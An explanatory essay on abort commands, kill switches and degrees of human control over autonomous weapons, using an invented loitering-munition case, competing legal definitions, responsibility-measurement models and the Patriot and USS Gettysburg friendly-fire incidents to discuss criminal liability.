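# Abort Commands and Kill Switches in Weapons: Degrees of Human Control and Criminal Liability

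## What abort commands and kill switches are, and whether a weapon that has one is autonomous

Some modern weapons find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and armed forces often keep a way to interrupt them. An abort command orders a weapon to break off an attack during a mission, after which the weapon may continue searching, return or wait. A kill switch is more drastic, because it disables or destroys the weapon, or ends its ability to attack, whatever it is doing at the time. Both matter to criminal law because a person who could have stopped an unlawful attack and did not is in a different position from a person who had no means of stopping it. They also matter to diplomacy because governments disagree about whether a weapon that somebody can stop is an autonomous weapon system (AWS), roughly, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further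 human action.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. An army launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Its task is to destroy armoured vehicles along a stretch of road. Software on board compares the camera's images with a stored profile of such vehicles. A civilian bus comes down the road, the software classifies it as an armoured vehicle, and the munition locks on. The case has five versions, which differ only in what a person can do about it:

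- **Version A:** the munition cannot attack until a person approves the strike.
- **Version B:** the munition will attack unless a person stops it. An operator with live video has 30 seconds to do so.
- **Version C:** the same arrangement, but the operator has 5 seconds.
- **Version D:** the operator's console has a stop button, but the enemy is jamming the radio link and pressing the button does nothing.
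- **Version E:** the manufacturer built no stop function.

The 30 seconds and the 5 seconds are abort windows. An abort window is the time between the first sign that an attack is going wrong and the last moment at which a stop command can still prevent the harm. Versions B and C are supervised weapons, often called "human on the loop", while version A is "human in the loop". Version D is an example of nominal control, a power to stop that exists on paper or on the console but that nobody could have used in time or with understanding. Control with a 5-second window may also be nominal, depending on what the operator can notice and understand in that time.

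### Ways of stopping a weapon

Stopping devices act at different moments, and some would not help the passengers on the bus, but people tend to call them all "kill switches".

The earliest opportunity is a target veto, by which an operator refuses a target before the weapon commits to it. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. This matches version A, where the bus drives on if the operator is distracted, asleep or dead, whereas in version B the weapon would strike it.

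An in-flight abort comes later, when the weapon is already on its way to a target. AeroVironment, the maker of the Switchblade family of loitering munitions, advertises a "wave-off" that lets the operator call off an attack and try again. This usually stops working after a certain point. According to Just Security, human operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 and gave up control only at the final dive, and the munition could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link. Some weapons can also be diverted, meaning that the operator sends them somewhere else. Since its Block IV version, the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile has carried a satellite link that lets controllers redirect it in flight. Diversion helps only if there is a safer place to send the weapon, and there may be none when it is over a busy road.

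Defensive guns have a hold-fire control. The American Phalanx, mounted on ships, and the German MANTIS, which protects bases, fire at incoming missiles or rockets faster than a person could aim. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, class both, along with Israel's Iron Dome interceptor, as systems under human supervision and veto. Holding fire stops the gun from shooting while its sensors keep tracking, but it does not recall rounds already fired.

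Remote shutdown turns off the whole weapon instead of cancelling one attack. It suits weapons that stay on the ground, such as the US Army's Spider, a set of hand-placed munitions that an operator can switch off from a distance to let friendly troops through. A flying munition is harder to switch off safely because it will fall with its warhead. Flying weapons therefore often self-destruct instead, either automatically or on command, as when a safety officer on a test range blows up a missile that has strayed.

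The automatic devices need no operator. The US Gator mine, which aircraft scatter over the ground, destroys itself after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on how the crew sets it. As early as 1907, a Hague convention on naval mines forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. These time limits protect people who come along later, but they would not help the bus, which the munition meets while it is still active.

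A weapon can also end its attack automatically when it loses its link. In a 2012 directive, since replaced, the U.S. Department of Defense told designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon cut off from its operator would not pick new targets. Under such a rule, jamming the link in version D would end the attack on the bus instead of making it unstoppable. But the enemy could then defeat every munition by jamming it, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can operate where radio control is impossible. An armed force that buys a weapon for that purpose is unlikely to want it to end its attack when the signal drops.

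Finally, some weapons cannot be recalled once fired. The Franco-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that release submunitions over a battlefield. Each submunition scans the ground for armoured vehicles as it falls, fires at one if its sensors find a match, and destroys itself if they do not. The gun crew has no link to the submunitions after firing. These shells do for a few seconds roughly what the munition in version E does for much longer. An ordinary bullet cannot be recalled either, yet nobody calls it autonomous. Whether a person can stop a weapon and whether a person chose its target are separate questions, and much of the disagreement over definitions comes from treating them as the same.

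### A five-level scale of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian scholars who wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out a scale that keeps the questions apart reasonably well. They adapted it from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Human control falls from one level to the next:

- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts any attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
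- **L3:** a program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
- **L4:** a program selects and attacks the target, while a person supervises and can override it or abort.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks in line with goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, and no person is involved after that.

Version A belongs at L3 and version E at L5. Versions B and C both belong at L4, because the scale records whether a supervisor can override the weapon but not whether the supervisor has thirty seconds or five to do it. Version D is harder to place. Its designers built an L4 weapon, but L4 requires a human who "retains the power" to override, and the operator of a jammed munition has lost that power. The weapon therefore operates at L5 for as long as the jamming lasts.

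The scale is part of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal for a treaty that would make L1 and L2 the default and allow lower levels of human control only as agreed exceptions. They would accept L4 for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, which covers Phalanx and MANTIS. They regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control. They argue that loitering always counts in favour of more human control because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

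The proposal is stricter than it first appears when applied to the bus. Versions B and C fail because a munition searching for targets along a road is not defending a site or a vehicle. Version A is also doubtful. For attacks on targets that turn up during a mission, Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept approval of the program's choice (L3) only in a structured setting where a human has confirmed that no civilians are present, and a road open to buses is not such a setting.

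They also reject the argument that a human controlled even version E, the munition with no stop function. That argument relies on what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, by choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that commanders learn little from planning about targets of opportunity, and that leaving a weapon unrestrained after launch is deeply problematic when civilians are around. The bus supports their point, because nobody knew it was coming and so nobody made any decision about it at the planning stage.

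### Who counts a stoppable weapon as autonomous

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. Existing definitions differ on whether a weapon with an abort command or kill switch is autonomous.

For the U.S. armed forces, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention" from an operator. The glossary's definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which operators can override. Under this definition, versions B, C, D and E are all autonomous weapons.

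The directive's glossary classes supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. The Congressional Research Service, for example, presents the directive as contrasting lethal autonomous weapons with supervised ones, as though an override made a weapon no longer autonomous.

To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Version C might not qualify, if five seconds is too short. Version D probably does, because the U.S. Department of Defense classifies a weapon by what it was designed to provide, and jamming during an attack does not change the design. A munition that selects and attacks targets by itself is autonomous whether or not it counts as operator-supervised, and whether or not its override works.

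Version A, by contrast, is semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator approves each strike. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as a separate class, meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. In the other versions, the army sends the munition against armoured vehicles, but this does not count as selecting a specific target group. The U.S. Department of Defense says that a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not.

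Some hard cases fall in between. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the original human choice has lapsed.

A weapon can also be impossible to stop without being autonomous. The directive classes some "fire and forget" munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. A crew firing BONUS shells at a column it has identified could plausibly meet that condition, although it can do nothing once the shells are in the air. Whether a weapon can be stopped therefore does not by itself determine whether the Pentagon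 classes it as autonomous.

This wording may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank brief, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Anyone applying the definitions to a weapon should check which version is in force.

**The UN expert group.** States have negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, described such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that delegations disagreed about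 including "identify" and that the chair restored it after an earlier draft left it out. The disagreement doesn't affect the bus example, because the munition's software identifies, selects, and engages the target.

By September 2026 the verb in the characterization had changed to "is capable of." The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that these words govern the whole characterization, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he told delegates. He also made a distinction about target groups that is close to the American one. A formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified is a specific group, but a category within which the system determines what to attack is not, and a weapon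 used against such a category still falls within the characterization.

The chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that the group had adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Austria, however, complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

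Versions B to E clearly meet a test of capability, because a munition that can be overridden is still capable of attacking without anyone's intervention. Version A may meet it too. If the approval step is only a software setting or a standing order in the unit, the munition could attack without approval if somebody changed the setting or the order, so it has the capability. Version A would clearly fail the test only if the approval step were built into the weapon so that it could not attack without approval.

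The American directive gives a different answer because its test is how people intend a weapon to function. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The Altius can carry out the whole mission by itself, but its users reportedly require an operator's consent to each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous because of the choice to let it act alone, not only because of its technical capacity, but the chair's explanation supports the opposite view.

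A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous because it could attack without a data connection to its operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator fully performs its strike missions. The two sides could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether to call the drone autonomous.

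**The ICRC.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of war, has long defined an AWS by the same functions of selection and attack. Under its definition, a person activates the weapon, but the strike is triggered when sensor data match a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the expert group's draft characterization "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. A stop button does not affect whether a weapon meets this definition. The weapon in version B of the bus example is still an AWS because no person chose the bus, even though an operator can interrupt the strike.

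**China.** China treated the stop button as decisive. In an April 2018 position paper it listed features that characterize lethal autonomous weapons, one of which was "impossibility for termination", as Lawfare quotes it: once started, there is no way to terminate the device. The list, given more fully in *China’s position on autonomous weapons*, has five items:

1. a payload large enough to kill;
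2. no human intervention or control during the entire execution of a task;
3. no way of terminating the device once someone has activated it;
4. indiscriminate effects, in that the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets;
5. evolution, in that the device learns autonomously through interaction with its environment.

Under this list, a weapon with a working abort command is not a lethal autonomous weapon. Versions B and C therefore fall outside China's 2018 definition, although they are autonomous weapons under the US one. Version E, which nobody can stop and which hits a bus by mistake, also falls outside China's definition if all five features are necessary. The munition looks for armoured vehicles and ignores everything its software places outside that class, so it does not attack regardless of target, and nothing in the case suggests that it learns in the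 field.

China later used these features for a different purpose. In a 2022 working paper, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains, it used five of them to define the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that states should prohibit. Other weapons may have autonomous functions, subject to regulation and "appropriate" human involvement, so China can accept that version B has autonomy and still exclude it from the ban. The Lieber Institute reads the five features as cumulative, meaning that a weapon lacking any one of them is not prohibited. Under that reading, a manufacturer could exempt an otherwise prohibited weapon by adding a stop button, even if no operator could realistically use it in time.

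**The United Kingdom and Norway.** In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for a system that can understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, although such oversight "may still be present". None of the five versions comes close to meeting this definition, because matching images to a profile is not understanding intent. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from the one generally used abroad. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, Norway described an AWS in that year's talks as a system that can search for, identify and engage targets with lethal force without human intervention. Versions B to E are autonomous by that description.

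| Version | Level on the scale | US directive, 2023 | UN expert group, 2026 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approval needed | L3 | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode | Inside, if it is capable of attacking without approval | Outside |
| B: 30 seconds to stop | L4 | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | Inside | Outside |
| C: 5 seconds to stop | L4 | Autonomous; doubtful whether operator-supervised | Inside | Outside |
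| D: link jammed | L4 by design, L5 in use | Autonomous | Inside | Outside |
| E: no stop function | L5 | Autonomous | Inside | Outside, unless it also attacks regardless of target and learns |

The American and UN approaches seem more useful for thinking about responsibility. Under them, classification depends on who, if anyone, chose the target, and how useful the power to stop the weapon was remains a separate question. The 2018 Chinese definition combines the two questions, so a stop button that does not work can be enough to keep a weapon from counting as autonomous. However a weapon is classified, a court would judge guilt by what people did and what they knew.

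### The law in brief

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties to an armed conflict fight, including whom and what they may attack. Its rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. The bus case is mainly about distinction, because the munition hits the bus as its target. If it had struck a real armoured vehicle with the bus alongside, the question would have been proportionality.

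A bus's status as a civilian object can change from hour to hour. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. This is one reason the ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The army in the invented case kept to that limit by sending the munition against armoured vehicles only. The restriction reduces the risk that a target's status will change, but software could still mistake a bus for something else.

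A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which an individual bears criminal responsibility, so not every violation is a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, includes intentionally directing attacks against civilians among such crimes. A prosecutor has to prove both a material and a mental element. The material element (*actus reus*) consists of the conduct, the circumstances and, for some crimes, the result. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind or fault that the offence requires, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Only people can have the mental element, so the munition's misclassification does not satisfy it, and the prosecutor has to find it, if it exists, among those who built, launched, commanded or supervised the weapon.

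Amoroso and Tamburrini expect it to be difficult to assign criminal responsibility. Commanders, manufacturers, engineers, programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each argue that their own role was limited and that the complex system's behaviour on the battlefield was hard to predict. In some cases a court may be unable to find intent, knowledge or recklessness in any of them, so nobody would be criminally liable for conduct that materially amounts to an international crime. Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

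## When the power to stop a weapon is real control

A prosecutor looking for someone to blame for the strike on the bus would probably start with the operator, who had the last chance to prevent it. How good that chance was depends on more than whether there was an abort button. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch advisory committee, Boutin (2021) considers it unclear whether being able to override an attack is enough for "meaningful human control", the standard that several states want such weapons to meet.

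A workable test for real control requires five conditions to hold at once: the link to the weapon works, the operator has enough time to stop it, enough information to see the error, and the authority to act, and the weapon responds to the abort command. Version B of the bus case, with its 30 seconds and live video, can meet all five, but if any one fails, the weapon will hit the bus.

Jamming removes the link and turns version B into version D. Cutting the window to 5 seconds turns it into version C.

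An operator can have the time and means to stop an attack but lack the information to decide whether to do so. Suppose the console shows no video, only a map symbol that means "armoured vehicle". The operator has 30 seconds and a working button, but no reason to press it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Roughly, people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. An operator who sees only the symbol fails this test, because they would believe "armoured vehicle" whether the object on the road was a tank or a bus. Their belief therefore can't serve as a check on the software. Operators also need information about their own weapon, such as which mode it is in.

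An operator lacks the authority to stop a weapon if standing orders allow only battalion headquarters to call off an attack. The operator may see a bus, phone headquarters, and still be waiting for an answer when the munition hits. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for a role that comes without the authority to carry it out. The case is harder if the operator could physically press the button but has orders not to, and the answer depends on what the law means by capacity to act.

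Finally, an abort command may not save the target. The weapon may have started a final dive during which its software ignores commands. Or it may break off as ordered, go back to searching the road, and lock on to the same bus again, because an abort command ends the attack without correcting the classification. Only a kill switch, or a command that also blocks that target, would prevent the weapon from locking on again.

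### A time budget

Whether a window is long enough depends on everything that must happen within it. The figures below are hypothetical. Timing starts when the munition locks on to the bus and stops when the munition has turned away. The last column is for a second munition, under the same operator, that locks on to another vehicle at the same moment.

| Step | Seconds needed | Elapsed, first munition | Elapsed, second munition |
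|---|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the console | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator notices it | 6 | 7 | 24 |
| Operator judges that the target is wrong | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| Operator presses the button | 1 | 18 | 35 |
| Command travels back | 1 | 19 | 36 |
| Munition diverts | 3 | 22 | 39 |

With one munition, the sequence takes 22 seconds, which leaves 8 seconds to spare in version B. In version C the window is 5 seconds, and the munition hits the bus before the operator has noticed the warning. Even if noticing and judging took no time, the remaining steps would take 6 seconds, so no operator in version C, however well trained, could stop the munition by reacting to the warning.

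The margin in version B is also smaller than it looks. If the operator takes 15 seconds instead of 6 to notice the warning, perhaps because nothing has happened for hours, the total rises to 31 seconds, which is too late to save the bus.

When two munitions lock on at the same time, the operator deals with the first and turns to the second only after 18 seconds. The second munition turns away after 39 seconds, which is 9 seconds too late. Noticing both warnings at once would save 6 seconds, but the second munition would still turn away 3 seconds too late. The operator could save both vehicles only if the second lock-on came at least 9 seconds after the first. The same switch therefore gives the operator control over only one of the two munitions, and which vehicle survives may depend on which warning the operator looks at first. Each additional simultaneous lock-on adds another 17 seconds.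 Control therefore depends as much on how many weapons a unit assigns to one person as on the design of the console.

### When the link fails

A munition that aborts its attack when it loses its link would spare the bus in version D only if it aborts in time. If jamming starts at lock-on, the software waits 10 seconds before treating the link as lost, and the munition needs another 3 seconds to divert, it turns away after 13 seconds. That is soon enough in a 30-second window but too late in a 5-second one. A shorter wait would make the munition safer, but it would also cause the munition to abandon good attacks whenever the signal dropped briefly.

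American policy has leaned towards breaking off attacks. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a rule in the Pentagon's 2012 directive that a weapon unable to complete an engagement as its operator intended should either end the engagement or seek more input from the operator before continuing. A jammed munition cannot get more input, so it would have to stop. Devitt reaches a similar view. A drone might normally confirm a target with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw.

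These arguments are about what designers ought to do, but armies that face heavy jamming want weapons built to work without a radio link. On such a weapon, like Russia's V2U, a stop button works only until the weapon enters jammed airspace.

Links can also fail without enemy interference. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's Link 16 network, which connects ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was also faulty and that the sailors on watch did not know it. A fault that nobody knows about is worse than an obvious one. In version D, an operator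 whose console does not show the jamming may press the button, assume that it worked, and look away. An operator who knew that the link was dead might at least radio troops near the road to halt the traffic.

### Attempts to put a number on control

Douer and Meyer, two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from the human in it. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, defines the human's share as

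Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is what the whole system ends up doing, in this case striking or not striking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements that the machine takes, Yₐ is its analysis of them (the probability it gives to each possible state of the world), and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1. The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is therefore the uncertainty that remains about the outcome for somebody who already knows everything the machine measured, inferred and chose. The model attributes whatever remains to the human. A score of 0 means that the machine settles the outcome, and a score of 1 means that the outcome is independent of the machine.

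For a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, Douer and Meyer simplify the formula to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification.

In an invented example, 100 vehicles pass along the road. The software classifies 50 as armoured and locks on to them, but 10 of these are civilian. It ignores the other 50. A careful operator vetoes exactly the 10 wrong attacks, so 40 of the 100 vehicles are hit, and the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is 0.97 bits. The outcome is certain for the vehicles the software ignores, so their entropy is 0. Those it locks on to are hit 80% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits. The average over the two equal halves is 0.36 bits. Dividing this by 0.97 gives the operator's share of the responsibility, 37%.

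Other operators can be put through the same calculation:

| Operator | Vetoes, out of 50 lock-ons | Wrong attacks stopped, out of 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes exactly the wrong attacks | 10 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Vetoes one lock-on in five at random | 10 on average | 2 on average | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 on average | 5 on average | 0.62 |
| Never vetoes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who vetoes one in five at random scores as high as the careful operator, and one who decides by coin toss scores much higher than either. This happens because the formula compares the outcome with the machine's classification rather than the correct one, so it counts random behaviour as a human contribution. The zero for an operator who never vetoes is also ambiguous. Someone asleep at the console would get it, as would someone whose button is dead and an alert operator whose software happened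 to make no mistakes, though only the alert operator had real control.

Douer and Meyer would have a partial answer. When they apply the model to weapons, they assume a rational operator who makes the best use of the available information, which rules out coin-tossing. They also designed the measure to compare systems in advance, by averaging over many future events, and not to judge one person after one strike. Their results are informative for that comparison. They measure the ability to tell targets from non-targets by sensitivity, d′, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of object. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, the human's share falls below 20%, and at more than triple it is close to zero. When their sensitivities are equal, the human's share is 40–60% if both are good at telling targets from non-targets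 and 60–80% if both are poor at it. A rational supervisor of a much better classifier will nearly always defer to it, so adding a supervisor changes little.

They also describe an older model that does look back at a single event. It gives a person responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference. In version B, pressing the button would have saved the bus, so N is 0 and an operator who fails to press it scores 1. In version D, the enemy's decision to jam would also have to change, so N is 1 and the operator scores 1/2, which seems far too high for someone whose button did not work.

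ResQu leaves out time, as its designers acknowledge. Versions A, B and C could all receive the same score because the model does not distinguish approving an attack from declining to veto one, or 5 seconds from 30.

By contrast, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) proposes rating what the equipment offers instead of how people behave. It scores state-run cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five aspects of human control and adds the scores using these weights: understanding the system (0.25), predicting its actions (0.25), override (0.30), time to intervene (0.10) and audit afterwards (0.10). Override scores 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable when it is needed, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment.

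The middle score is sensible because it marks down a munition with a jammable radio before anybody jams it. Version E would get 0, and the munition in versions B, C and D would get 0.5 if its only link is an ordinary radio. But the proposal barely distinguishes a 30-second window from a 5-second one. The time score runs from 0, when an action is irreversible as soon as it is visible, to 1, when there are hours to react. Both windows score close to 0, and time counts for only a tenth of the total. A weapon with a perfectly reliable abort channel and no time to use it would still get the full 0.30 for override.

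Nayak and colleagues call the 0.30 weight on override a design choice and have not fitted it to data. To support treating override as important, they cite guidance from the ICRC and the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. They also cite a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry consistently chose human oversight as one of the most important values for autonomous weapons. None of these sources provides a number for the weight. Nayak and colleagues specify a panel of 8 to 15 experts who could set the weights, but they have not convened it.

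Their main finding does not depend on the weight. None of the eleven real cyber operations they score gets more than 0.61 for override, and all eleven fall short of their standard on each of the five aspects. The only system that passes is hypothetical. Three instances of a language model independently scored it at 0.80 to 0.82 instead of 0.91. Those scores are below the pass mark of 0.875 that applies when the target most likely to be civilian has an 85% chance of being civilian.

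### Whether people use the switch

The best-documented test of human supervision in combat is the American Patriot, which fires interceptors at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had followed the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, as in version A. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as in versions B and C. In either mode, an operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

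During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22, and both crew members died. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, and the Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) does not name the Patriot's operating mode, but it describes a Patriot crew that had about one minute to decide and chose to fire.

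A minute is twice the window in version B, but it was not enough. The crew lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They saw a symbol on a screen, received no transponder reply, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had time to wait, but no information that gave them a reason to. The U.S. Central Command found that they had fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

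After that, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2 radar interference produced a false missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In automatic mode that amounted to an order to fire. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor struck a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

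The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary, instead says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference affects blame, because an officer who orders a launch has mistakenly decided to attack, while one who orders readiness has misunderstood the controls. The two accounts also show different official attitudes to the in-flight abort. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the abort command gave only nominal control,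 even if the link and the missile worked and the officer had the authority to abort.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the campaign, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, weak communications and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very small error rate was likely to cause a mistaken engagement eventually. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

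To use their power to stop the weapon, Patriot operators would have needed to be skilled at keeping track of aircraft. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of those skills atrophy. About a decade later DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

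As a cruder, immediate remedy in 2003, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the units to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this removed the Patriot from combat. It fired no more missiles in that campaign.

The USS Gettysburg is a more recent case, but it concerns the ability to stop an attack rather than the supervision of an autonomous one, because people aboard the cruiser chose to fire. The ship launched two missiles at American F/A-18s within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times's account of the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire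 for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The illustrative budget above allows 18 seconds from lock-on to pressing the button. By the time commanders understood what was happening, it was too late to save the first jet, but the delay shows how long a trained team can go without giving a simple order when nobody is sure of the situation.

According to The War Zone, the investigators found the ship's captain responsible for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command said the Navy had taken "appropriate accountability actions", but officials have refused to say what those actions were or who else they affected.

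These accidents suggest why people fail to intervene, but they cannot show how often, because investigators rarely write long reports about attacks that an operator called off in time. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine and follow its recommendations, which Boutin argues can make formal control superficial. Operators also struggle to stay vigilant. The general who asked for Hawley's inquiry described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People who only monitor a system are slower to notice problems and to take over, and Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect otherwise. In the time budget, boredom lengthens the 6 seconds for noticing, and over-trust can remove the 10 seconds for judging.

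This is also why requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto, even though ResQu treats the two alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator responds in time to 80% of warnings and, when responding, recognises a bus 90% of the time. Under version A, which requires approval, the attack is missed if the operator does not respond in time. The munition hits the bus only if the operator responds but fails to recognise it, which happens 8% of the time. Under version B, which allows a veto, the munition also hits the bus whenever the operator does not respond in time, which raises the figure to 28%.

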